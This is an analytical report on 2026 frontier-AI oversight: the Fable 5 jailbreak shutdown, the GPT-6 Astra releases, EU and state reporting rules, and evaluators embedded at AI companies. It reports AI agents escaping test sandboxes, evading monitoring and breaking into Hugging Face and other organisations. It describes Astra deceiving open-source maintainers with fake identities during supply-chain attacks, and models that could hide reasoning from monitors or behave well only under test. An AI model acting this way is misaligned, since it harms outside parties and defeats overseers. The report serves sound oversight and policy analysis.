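If the capability gain is zero, evaluators stop scoring and rate the jailbreak 0. Anthropic gives the example of jailbreaking a model to find Log4Shell, a notorious flaw in widely used software. The jailbreak would have been serious in December 2021, when, the example assumes, no other tool could find the flaw. Today it would score 0 because every scanner detects Log4Shell. Evaluators can raise the final level if they think the formula understates the danger, but they can't lower it.

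By Anthropic's comparison with other models, Amazon's finding would presumably also score 0. An official who believed that the technique gave access to Mythos-level skills would score it much higher. The scale wouldn't have settled the argument by itself, but it would have narrowed it to what the technique lets an attacker do that other tools don't, which testers can measure. They might have had an answer in a few days if they had a set of hard tasks ready and worked at the speed of UK AISI's automated tests. Both sides would also have to accept whoever did the scoring, since a developer has an interest in a low score.

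A shared technical channel would have been more useful in the first 24 hours. Amazon could have sent its prompts to Anthropic and CAISI at the same time, and CAISI could have told Treasury Secretary Bessent whether it had reproduced the results and how weaker models responded to the same prompts. Instead, an executive described the jailbreak to Bessent, and Anthropic received a deadline without the evidence.

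Anthropic has since promised to notify the government of significant jailbreaks, share its fixes for independent testing and monitor its main reporting channels around the clock. Officials have made no similar public promise to send a developer the exact prompts when a third party reports a jailbreak to the government.

Anthropic hasn't said when the new classifier was ready, so it is hard to say how many of the 18 days all this would have saved. If the classifier was ready only in the last week of June, a better channel might have brought the repair forward by just a few days. Eighteen days is not unusually long for repairing a safeguard, since OpenAI's rounds of testing and repair for ChatGPT agent took up to 19 days each on average. Leaving Fable 5 online during the repair would have prevented more of the downtime. OpenAI took a similar approach when it launched GPT-5 with one patch unfinished.

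Officials might have agreed to that. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the shutdown "would have never happened" if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access. A channel that let Anthropic start a repair on Thursday night, with CAISI watching, could have met that demand. The channel would have helped much less with Mythos 5, because a severity scale doesn't measure whether a Korean telephone company is a safe customer.

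### The dated chain

| Step | Date in 2026 | What happened | Not public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests before launch | Weeks before 9 June | The US government, UK AISI and others attacked the safeguards and found no universal jailbreak | CAISI's results; what officials approved |
| Finding | 9–11 June | Amazon's researchers found a jailbreak in Fable 5 | Exact date; full report |
| Warning to the developer | By 12 June | Amazon notified Anthropic | Date; Anthropic's first response |
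| Warning to government | 11 June | Jassy told White House officials, then Bessent; Amazon shared its report that night | What at least five other companies reported |
| Decision | 12 June, letter received at 5:21 pm | Lutnick required a licence for foreign nationals to use either model | Who made the case for the order; any government test of the jailbreak |
| Withdrawal | 12 June, by about 10 pm | Anthropic shut off both models for all users | – |
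| Repair and retest | 12–30 June | Anthropic trained a new classifier; CAISI tested the old and new safeguards | Date of completion; CAISI's own report |
| Partial return | 26 June | Lutnick allowed Mythos 5 for approved organisations | How he chose them |
| Full return | 30 June–1 July | The government lifted the controls; Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day | The government's reasons; when foreign partners regained Mythos 5 |

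## GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra: releases staged around government review

On 26 June 2026, two weeks after the Commerce Department's order led Anthropic to shut off Claude Fable 5, OpenAI announced its GPT-5.6 models. At the federal government's request, it gave them only to a small group of partners at first, then released them to the public on 9 July. OpenAI's next flagship, GPT-6 Astra, went through the government's new voluntary review before its release in September. OpenAI rated Astra as more dangerous than GPT-5.6 but said officials asked for no changes to its safety measures.

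### The GPT-5.6 preview

OpenAI showed government officials its plans and the models' capabilities before the launch, according to OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026). The officials asked for a limited preview, and OpenAI told them who was taking part. The Next Web (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that the government had a larger role and approved access customer by customer. The Stack, also citing Bloomberg, reports that there were 20 partners. The agencies had not yet written the framework for choosing partners under Executive Order 14409.

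OpenAI's announcement doesn't cite a dangerous finding as the reason for the request. The company judged that Sol, the strongest of the three GPT-5.6 models, fell short of "Critical", the top capability threshold in its safety rules, the Preparedness Framework. In tests on the browsers Chromium and Firefox, Sol found bugs and some parts of an exploit but didn't build a complete attack by itself. On ExploitBench, a test of exploit writing, it was competitive with Claude Mythos Preview while producing about a third as much text. That result may be enough to explain the request, since the administration had made Mythos its bar for intervening. OpenAI also had good reason to agree, because it had just seen Anthropic lose its product within hours of arguing with officials.

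OpenAI did much of its attack testing before the preview. Its automated search for universal jailbreaks used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an A100, a common AI chip. Outside experts kept attacking the safeguards while the partners used the models. OpenAI wanted to learn from the partners how often the safeguards disrupted normal work. The safeguards sometimes pause an answer while a larger model reviews the conversation, and they can block a programmer who is doing nothing wrong. Twenty organisations can reveal common problems but will miss many rare ones.

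Neither OpenAI nor the government seems to have published any findings from the preview, so it is unclear whether anything changed in the 13 days before the public release.

OpenAI wrote that such government control of access should not become the "long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from users, developers, businesses, foreign partners and people defending networks. It called the preview a short-term step while it worked with the administration on a repeatable process. OpenAI had a commercial interest in making this argument, and for most customers, 13 more days with an older model is a small loss. The argument is stronger for network defenders outside the chosen group, particularly once attackers can get a comparable model elsewhere. If Bloomberg's account is right, approving customers one at a time also took up officials' time, though OpenAI did not raise that objection.

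### What the Critical threshold requires

On 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The company expanded its safety testing and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives two conditions, either of which is enough for a Critical rating:

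- The model can find and exploit zero-days, which are flaws unknown to the software's makers, of every severity in many hardened critical systems without human help.
- The model can devise a new kind of attack on hardened targets and carry it out from start to finish, given only a broad goal.

A Critical rating requires safeguards during development as well as before release, because a model this capable could do damage from inside the company.

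OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which uses 41 known flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Chrome. Some of these flaws were probably in its training data. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given and instead used another that it recalled. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 flaws disclosed more recently. Astra did far better than Sol on these and also used two previously unknown flaws during the test.

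OpenAI's experts then had Astra attack a widely used, hardened browser and a hardened operating system. The experts could supervise for safety but not offer ideas. Astra broke out of the browser's sandbox after 29 hours, but the experts found that the build it had attacked lacked some of the production defences. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. On the operating system, it went from an ordinary user's rights to full control within 12 hours.

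One browser and one operating system are too few to count as "many" critical systems. Irregular, a security firm that also tested Astra, found that it solved 86 of 226 challenges in real software and hardware, while Sol solved 34. Irregular observed no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI seems to have interpreted its own threshold cautiously, as it did for biology with ChatGPT agent in 2025.

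UK AISI produced better evidence on the second condition three months after the release. Its Zero Energy range simulates a hardened company network with no deliberately planted way in. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra took over the research systems in every completed run, with a median time of 42.6 hours and a median cost of $429, while Sol failed every time. The network had automated protection but no security staff watching it, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than UK AISI had intended.

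### The review in August

OpenAI declared on 1 September that Astra had reached the threshold, and began the rollout on 3 September. It could move quickly because it had been preparing for a Critical rating since early August, strengthening safeguards while it was still assessing the model. In the company's tests with cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for Sol. A new monitor reads the model's reasoning and actions and can stop a task that seems to go beyond what the user wanted. Four private firms looked for jailbreaks and found none that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. OpenAI's own automated search did find some, and the company says it put mitigations in place. Its internal Safety Advisory Group recommended the release, and its leadership made the decision.

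Altman told reporters that Astra had gone through the White House's voluntary review and that officials had requested no changes to its safety measures, according to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra can detect high-severity security flaws*. The submission date is not public. The White House had planned to discuss its finished framework with industry on 4 August, 30 days before the rollout. If OpenAI handed the model over on 7 August, when it gave its first public warning, agencies had 27 days to review it, but they may have had more time or much less.

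It is not public which American agencies tested Astra or what they found. Altman's statement leaves open whether they were satisfied with the safeguards or ran out of time.

UK AISI also tested Astra before its release, but had limited time and could not finish testing whether monitors would catch the model misbehaving in long tasks. It found that Astra could control the content of its written reasoning far better than Sol, which could help it hide something from a monitor. Apollo Research, a private evaluator, had three days with a nearly final version. Even if the government's window was long, outside testers had little time with a version close to the released one.

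OpenAI limited who could use GPT-6 Astra and what they could do with it. Organisations in Daybreak, its programme for cyber defenders, got access first, and paying customers were to follow within days, though The Straits Times' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra* reported that users on the free and cheapest paid plans would get no access. A small group of testers got the strongest hacking functions first, and access through a setting called Daybreak Blue was to follow. In OpenAI's tests, standard Astra completed 2.4 per cent of tasks requiring a demonstration exploit, compared with 92 per cent for Astra with Daybreak Blue.

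This arrangement partly addresses OpenAI's complaint about the GPT-5.6 preview, since most customers can use the model for ordinary work while the riskiest functions stay restricted. But it works only as well as the safeguards that separate the two groups, because a jailbreak could give an ordinary customer the functions OpenAI meant for vetted defenders.

### UK AISI's supply-chain test

A supply-chain attack plants malicious code in software that other people will install. UK AISI designed a test for this after AI agents had attacked real open-source projects. In July, agents in its own laboratory had also gone beyond the limits of their test in 10 of 122 runs. Most of the 19 actions involved came from Mythos 5, and two came from Sol. UK AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert, and it needed no outside permission because the machines were its own.

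In the new test, Astra faced a difficult hacking exercise in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Other language models generated the replies to its commands, so no real network was involved. UK AISI switched off the classifiers that normally block hacking.

Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reported that Astra completed a supply-chain attack on targets outside the exercise in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for Sol and none for the older GPT-5.5. Astra invented identities to deceive developers, made harmless contributions to win their trust, and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. It often asked for permission first and received an automated reply that said to use its best judgement. It sometimes took this as approval, even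 when it had recognised that the reply was automated.

Astra often considered that its surroundings might be simulated. The result is much less worrying if it attacks only when it has correctly concluded that they are. But in earlier incidents, models from other companies had wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before they attacked. The task's wording also had a large effect. When UK AISI ruled out internet access more explicitly, such behaviour fell from 60 of 499 runs to 2 of 500.

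OpenAI's own testing had suggested the opposite. In a test based on the July attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI placed a tempting but forbidden target next to a very hard exercise. Sol went for the target in 56 per cent of runs and Astra never did. OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model, the one most likely to act as its users and developers intend. Both results can be true, because a model may have learned to avoid one kind of target without learning to respect limits in general. On 9 September OpenAI revised its system card to explain how the test related to Astra's training, and added that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

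### When OpenAI knew

UK AISI published its findings on 28 September, 25 days after the rollout began. OpenAI had the main result by 3 September, when its system card described the test, the fake identities and the malicious code. Gooding had written about the attacks by 8 September, in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. The date UK AISI told OpenAI is not public.

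The card reports the behaviour in 60 of 499 runs, or 12 per cent, well below the 29.2 per cent published later. With so many runs, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. UK AISI was still doing follow-up experiments when the card appeared, so the later figure may come from new runs or a different set-up, or the two figures may count different things. OpenAI may therefore have known about the behaviour before the release without knowing the higher rate.

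Testers can publish their findings weeks after a release without harming the deployment decision, as long as the developer had their private report in time. The private report goes to people who can repair the model or hold it back, so it is useful as soon as it arrives, even if it is rough. The published version informs customers, rival developers and other governments, so testers have to check it more thoroughly and remove whatever would help an attacker.

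It can still leave customers with the wrong impression. The card's opening summary called Astra "better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol", but the card gave no figure for Sol in its account of UK AISI's test. Customers learned only on 28 September that Astra had completed attacks in this test more than four times as often as Sol. It is not public whether OpenAI had that comparison at launch, and there is no public sign that UK AISI's result changed the release.

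### GPT-6.1 Astra and its replacement

On the day UK AISI published, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October. Reuters, relaying the report, said the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in OpenAI's internal tests. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* also links the suspension to the kind of behaviour UK AISI had found.

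OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra after a government tester had seen it attack targets outside its task, but held back a successor when its own tests revealed a similar fault. The successor's fault may have been more severe, but outsiders can't check that without the internal results. OpenAI also trusted its own tests of Astra, which looked reassuring. By late September Astra was already on sale, so OpenAI had less to lose by holding back the successor. The risk had also become more concrete, since Australia's prime minister had just confirmed that an OpenAI agent had broken into the country's Medicare statistics portal.

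Managers can learn the result of an internal test the same day. OpenAI has not published the date of the finding or the decision, so it is unknown whether that happened here.

GPT-6.1 Astra appears never to have reached the public, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November instead. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* compares the new Astra with GPT-6 Astra, but the new Sol with GPT-6.1 Sol, which suggests that only the smaller 6.1 model was released. It is unclear whether GPT-6.2 Astra is a repaired GPT-6.1 Astra or a separate model. GPT-6.2 Astra also has a Critical rating for hacking, and it is the first model OpenAI has released with a High rating for the ability to speed up AI development, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026).

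OpenAI told TRT Haber that UK AISI tested a version of GPT-6.2 Astra before its release (*OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*). The model solved the Zero Energy range in every completed run, once in only 5 hours and 18 minutes. The institute had expected the range to challenge models for months. It shared the results with the prime minister before publishing them on 1 December, about two weeks after the release. Publishing the results, rather than reporting them only to OpenAI, allowed other organisations to respond. On publication, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to review their defences and warned that risk assessments from 2025 or earlier were probably out of date.

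### The dated chain

| Case | Who found what | Who was told | Who decided | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | OpenAI, by 26 June 2026: strong hacking skill, below Critical; any government finding not public | US officials, before 26 June; date not public | Government asked for a limited preview; OpenAI agreed | Partners only from 26 June, public release on 9 July; changes made in between not public |
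| GPT-6 Astra, capability | OpenAI, by 7 August: possibly Critical; confirmed by 1 September | The public, 7 August; US reviewers, date not public | OpenAI's leadership, on its safety group's advice; date not public | Stronger safeguards; staged release from 3 September; officials requested no changes, by OpenAI's account |
| GPT-6 Astra, supply-chain attacks | UK AISI, before 3 September; date not public | OpenAI, by 3 September; the public, in OpenAI's card that day and UK AISI's post of 28 September | OpenAI went ahead with the release | No change on record |
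| GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI, by 28 September: did not reliably stay within its authorised scope; date not public | Managers; date not public | OpenAI, by 28 September; person not public | October release shelved; GPT-6.2 Astra released in mid-November |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | UK AISI: solved the hardened range; date of test not public | Prime minister, shortly before 1 December; OpenAI, date not public | OpenAI released it in mid-November | Part the result played in the release not public; official warning to British organisations on 1 December |

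## Reporting deadlines and access powers in EU and US state law

OpenAI submitted GPT-6 Astra to American officials under Executive Order 14409, which sets up a voluntary testing window. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report, and since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to fine those that fail to do so. California and New York have set deadlines for reporting serious incidents, and Illinois's SB 315 adds annual audits.

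### What the AI Office learns before a release

The AI Office, part of the Commission, supervises developers of general-purpose models. The strictest duties apply to models "with systemic risk", which rival the most advanced models in capability and could cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations belongs in this group.

Under Article 52 in the European Commission's consolidated text, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the condition or of learning that it will. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112* explains that companies often know early because they plan their computing long before they train a model. The AI Office may therefore hear of a model before anyone can test it. But the notice only has to show that the model meets the condition, and doesn't have to include findings about what the model can do.

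The later deadlines come from a voluntary code, the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), which sets out what developers of these models should do about safety and security. Its signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). A company may also prove in other ways that it complies with the Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025).

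A signatory must approve a safety framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission, and at least two weeks before release. It must complete a full risk assessment before release and give the AI Office a Model Report by release day. The report must explain why the company considers the risks acceptable, how it decided to go ahead, and whether outside evaluators' findings informed the decision. Most of the American and British cases lack this information.

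The AI Office may get the full report too late to influence the release, however. If it believes a company is acting in good faith, the company can deliver the report up to 15 business days after the release. The company must send an interim report without delay, but that report need not include the detailed test results. Claude Fable 5 was released on 9 June 2026, so its full report could have arrived as late as 30 June, the day the US government lifted its controls on the model.

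### Four weeks for outside evaluators

The Code requires signatories to have qualified independent evaluators test a model before release, unless the model is no riskier than one already assessed or the company has searched early and found nobody suitable. Evaluators should get the version with the fewest safeguards and enough time to design, run and analyse their tests. The Code gives "at least 20 business days" as an example of a suitable period for most risks and methods.

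The Code's example of four weeks is much longer than the three days Apollo Research had with a nearly final version of GPT-6 Astra. But like the 30-day American window, it is probably too short for a model that raises many concerns. Because it is only an example, a company could also argue that a familiar test takes less time. The Code sets no minimum gap between the end of testing and release, so an evaluator could report a serious problem the evening before launch.

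### How fast developers must report incidents

EU deadlines for reporting incidents depend on the kind of harm. They run from when the developer learns, or has good reason to suspect, that its model was involved.

| Source | What the developer must do | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act | Notify the Commission of a model with systemic risk | 2 weeks after meeting the condition or learning that the model will meet it |
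| EU Code | Approve a safety framework | 4 weeks after notification and 2 weeks before release |
| EU Code | Deliver the Model Report | By release, or up to 15 business days later with an interim report |
| EU Code | Report serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU Code | Report a serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| EU Code | Report a death | 10 days |
| EU Code | Report serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 days |
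| EU Code | Send updates and a final report | Every 4 weeks; final report within 60 days of resolving the incident |
| California, SB 53 | Report a critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery |
| California, SB 53 | Report an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |
| New York, RAISE Act | Report a safety incident | 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Undergo an audit | Every year |

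New York's deadline, which applies from 1 January 2027, is shorter than California's ordinary one, but California's emergency deadline is the shortest of all. Whether a deadline applies also depends on how the rules define an incident. Under SB 53, the theft of a model or a loss of control over it counts as a critical safety incident only if someone is hurt or killed. A separate category covers a model that deceives its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. A hacking attack by an AI agent may therefore fall outside California's deadline if it injures nobody, while the EU Code allows five days to report it.

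Deadlines that run from when a company learns of an incident are fair to companies, but they reward those that monitor their models poorly, because a company that finds a breach three months late can still meet a five-day deadline. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three organisations during tests dating back to April, according to the Anadolu Agency.

An annual audit can reveal such poor monitoring, but it comes too late for most deployment decisions. OpenAI announced GPT-5.6, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra within five months, so all three might already be on sale before an annual audit took place.

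### What a deadline does not settle

Most of the findings in the earlier cases, including Amazon's jailbreak of Fable 5, would not have triggered any of these incident-reporting deadlines, because they came from tests and had harmed nobody. Under the Code, the developer might have to update its Model Report after such a finding, but only "within a reasonable amount of time", and the AI Office would receive the update up to five business days after that. Amazon's warning reached the American cabinet much faster.

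A prompt report may also contain too little to act on. Under the Code, the first report on an incident covers what happened, who was harmed, which model was involved and what the company is doing about it. The analysis of the cause, including the inputs that led to the failure, can come later. The delay is reasonable because a company can hardly explain a complex failure in two days, but it means other developers and government testers could wait weeks for the inputs they need to reproduce the problem.

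The recipient must also be able to understand the report. California's ordinary reports go to the Office of Emergency Services, which also handles earthquakes and wildfires, and urgent ones can go to the police. New York placed its AI office in the department that supervises banks and insurers. Both states can hire specialists, but a police officer who receives a 24-hour report about a model's behaviour will probably have to ask the developer what it means.

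The Code allows a signatory to proceed only if it judges the risks acceptable. Otherwise, the signatory must withhold, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards and assess the risks again. The signatory writes its own criteria, but they must include measurable levels of risk. Many of the frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored in 2025 lacked such levels. The Code does not require the AI Office to reply to a Model Report or an incident report.

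### The Commission's powers

The EU's AI Office can demand documents and information from developers. If the answers are insufficient, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, Article 92 of the AI Act lets it evaluate the model itself or through independent experts. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows testers as much access as the developer's own employees, including access to the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. The European Commission can also make the developer switch off logs that would reveal what the testers are doing, and it sets the deadline for access case by case.

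Under Article 93, the Commission can ask a developer to add safeguards or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. The 3 per cent limit applies to any company with turnover above €500 million.

The Commission cannot fine a company quickly because it must give the company at least 21 days to answer its preliminary findings. In an emergency, it can order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings. It needs evidence of an urgent risk of serious damage and of an apparent breach of the Act. A developer that has honestly assessed and reported a dangerous capability may not have committed a breach. A company might also challenge the Commission's power to order interim measures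 in court, since that power appears in the implementing regulation but not in Articles 92 or 93 of the Act.

### The first requests for information

The AI Office first used its investigatory powers in late August. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, it sent one set of requests to developers of advanced models about security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release, and another to more than 30 companies about copyright and training data.

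Mondaq dates the requests to 29 August, but Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, gives 24 August. The earlier date seems more likely for at least some of them, since 29 August was a Saturday. Mondaq also calls the requests legally binding, while Mätzler says they were titled "Simple request for information". For some AI systems, a company does not have to answer a simple request, though it risks a fine if its answer is misleading. For general-purpose models, the Act allows fines for failing to comply with a request, so a developer would be unwise to leave one unanswered because of its title.

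The Commission did not name the recipients at first, but in October its technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, confirmed that they included OpenAI and Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), relaying Euronews, links the requests to attacks that the companies' agents carried out over the summer on Hugging Face and three other organisations. OpenAI had notified the EU of the Hugging Face attack under the AI Act, according to a headline in Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient and asked for more.

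Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents, probably because it exempts testing before a model goes on the market and the agents' attacks happened during tests. If the exemption applies, the Commission's powers are weakest when a warning could still change a release.

The Commission was still reviewing replies on 11 October, according to Arab48. By 2 December, 100 days after the earlier of the two dates, no evaluation, market restriction or fine under these powers was publicly known. The AI Office may also be unable to test models quickly itself. In September the Commission was still building secure environments for testing advanced models, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

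### Should a regulator approve each release?

None of these laws requires a developer to wait for official approval. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggests that regulators could eventually use independent tests to decide whether to authorise potentially high-risk models. If the tests did not show that a model was acceptably safe, the regulator could require more tests, stronger safeguards or further training. Regulators might also approve the largest training runs in advance, as they do for rocket launches and some biological experiments.

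Requiring approval would delay harmless models as well as dangerous ones. Belfield replies that a threshold based on computing power would exempt smaller models, and that only a few companies train frontier models, and only once or twice a year. Testing during training would also catch some problems earlier.

The reply is only partly convincing now. Companies release new models more often than Belfield expected them to train one, even if several releases share a training run. Tests during training can shorten the final check, but a later checkpoint may be more capable than the one tested, as with Claude Mythos Preview. Belfield also argues that compliance would cost little compared with development, but the delay may cost more than the compliance work. At the $5 million a day assumed in the earlier invented example, a four-week wait would cost $140 million.

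An approval requirement, by contrast, would oblige a named authority to answer. De Mooy proposes a time limit for American reviews, after which a model could be released by default. Such a limit would keep the authority from blocking a model simply by being slow, but it would also let a dangerous model through if the authority had too few testers to finish the review in time.

While the AI Office is still building its test environments, a smaller change seems more practical. The EU could require the full Model Report two or three weeks before release and reserve its power to intervene for urgent cases. Most models would then launch on schedule, and officials would have the evidence in time to act on it.

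### The dated chain

| Step | Date in 2026 | What happened | Not public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding | 20 July for OpenAI; by 30 July for Anthropic | The companies found that their agents had probably attacked outside organisations | When each first suspected it |
| Warning to the regulator | By late August | OpenAI notified the EU of the Hugging Face attack | Exact date; when Anthropic informed the AI Office |
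| Request | 24 or 29 August | The AI Office asked for information on security, outside evaluation and monitoring | Exact questions; deadline for replies |
| Review | Under way on 11 October | The Commission was examining companies' replies | Contents of the replies |
| Decision | None public by 2 December | No known evaluation, restriction or fine | Whether the AI Office plans to act |
| Change | None on record | No known change to a model because of the requests | Any changes the companies agreed to privately |

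## Independent evaluators working inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Under the EU's code of practice, the AI Office may get the full report on a model only after the model's release, and outside testers often get the model only days before it is released. Since March 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI have let small teams of independent evaluators work inside their offices, where they can examine models and the systems around them earlier. The best known of these evaluators is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a Californian non-profit that tests frontier models.

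### Which delays embedding removes

An outside evaluator usually tests one checkpoint through an API, an interface for sending prompts to a model over the internet. These tests can show whether the model can write an exploit, but they reveal little about what it can reach inside the company or whether anyone there would notice if it misbehaved. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) argue in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a paper from the research organisation GovAI, that such risks depend on live systems that a developer can hardly reproduce for an outsider. These risks arise before release because developers already use their strongest models to write code and run experiments.

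Arranging access is the first delay that embedding evaluators can remove. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' biological abilities, got four business days to test GPT-6 Astra before its release, though OpenAI had agreed to five, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. Under a standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. A team that already has its contracts, laptops and permissions can start as soon as there is something to test. In the earlier hypothetical example, that would save the three days set aside for access.

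An embedded team also spends less time learning the company's systems and waiting for answers. A visiting evaluator may need days to understand how a developer's software fits together, and then has to relearn it at the next visit. An embedded evaluator can ask the engineer who wrote the software and follow up the same afternoon.

Testing a model before it is finished probably saves the most time. Charnock and colleagues relay a warning from Apollo Research about scheming, in which a model appears to follow instructions while secretly pursuing another goal. Signs of scheming may increase during training and then disappear because the model has learned to hide its reasoning. A tester who gets only the final checkpoint would miss them. Testers can examine earlier checkpoints during training without delaying the release, which leaves only a final check for the last few days.

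Apollo Research (2026) also warns that a deceptive model may recognise a test and behave well until it is deployed. An embedded evaluator can compare test results with records of the model's everyday work in the company, where it has less reason to suspect a test.

Embedding evaluators inside a company does little to shorten the time needed to fix problems, and a manager still has to make the deployment decision. Analysis may even take longer, because the evaluators have far more to read.

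### Three weeks at Anthropic

In March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking part of the system that monitors the company's own AI agents. The employee found several weaknesses that Anthropic had not known about. Charnock and colleagues report that METR described one of them as "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of the company's infrastructure. Anthropic acted quickly on some of the serious findings.

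This is good evidence that an outsider working inside a company can find real faults. In three weeks, one person found problems that Anthropic's staff had missed, and Anthropic could confirm them by repeating the attacks. But the review covered only some of the monitoring, and neither side had committed to a second review. METR's public report also did not describe any formal procedure for what would happen if Anthropic refused to fix a weakness.

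The review left out a lot, as events soon showed. Anthropic's models broke into three organisations during misconfigured tests that dated back to April. An evaluator who had spent March studying the monitoring of everyday agents would not necessarily have looked at how the company set up its tests.

### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in an internal hacking test escaped their isolated environment, evaded OpenAI's monitoring and broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. It then invited METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how people might lose control of AI systems, to its offices to investigate the agents' behaviour.

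The investigators had planned to spend two days on site, but OpenAI agreed to two more visits after early drafts of the report revealed gaps, for a total of six days. The investigators could ask how OpenAI had compiled the data they were reading, and they obtained a fuller set of transcripts. But they could not query the model involved or directly inspect the infrastructure data. METR counted about 1,200 agents, some 700 of which had joined the attack, so the investigators had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. The investigators concluded that one of the attacking agents' main motives was to understand how the test's scoring program worked.

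METR published its report on 26 August, 37 days after OpenAI identified its agents as the likely attackers. The investigators spent only six of those days on site. It is unclear how much of the remaining time went to negotiation, analysis, drafting and redaction, but a team already working at OpenAI could have skipped the negotiation and read the transcripts in the first week. It might also have found the gaps in monitoring before the attack, though the Anthropic pilot illustrates that evaluators miss faults in areas they don't examine.

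OpenAI later wrote that the incident had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", according to Charnock and colleagues. A company that has been through such an incident has its own reasons to spend money on preventing another.

### The promises of September

On 12 September Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed that every frontier company give "ongoing, employee-like access" to a team of embedded evaluators, and said Anthropic would do so whatever the others did. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes the passage in full. The evaluators would check whether a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help judge models during and after training. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Sam Altman promised the same day that OpenAI would match the commitment.

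Six days later Anthropic named the consulting company Accenture as its first partner. The heads of xAI and Microsoft also expressed support for embedded evaluation, though Microsoft's Satya Nadella warned against leaving oversight to a handful of organisations, according to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*.

On 29 September Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI signed a voluntary accord at the White House. They pledged to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" who would assess their safety practices. This promise is much weaker than Amodei's, because an auditor who visits for a week and reads selected documents could satisfy it. But the accord extended some outside scrutiny to companies that had promised none earlier that month.

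### Who has moved in since

METR's staff were the first to get employee-like access under the new arrangements. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had started work. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported that the team had six people, with company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. The team cannot access customer data, legally privileged documents or the design of the models.

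OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names four organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce is a non-profit research laboratory, and Goodfire studies what happens inside a model as it produces an answer.

| Evaluator | Company | Task | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Assess risks and publish the results | Six staff; ongoing; publishes without approval, subject to redactions |
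| Accenture | Anthropic | Test models, their alignment and their safeguards | Anthropic pays; access limited at first |
| SecureBio | Anthropic | Review the chemical and biological chapter of a risk report | Needs approval to publish |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Check whether models could secretly work against their developer | Six staff for four months |
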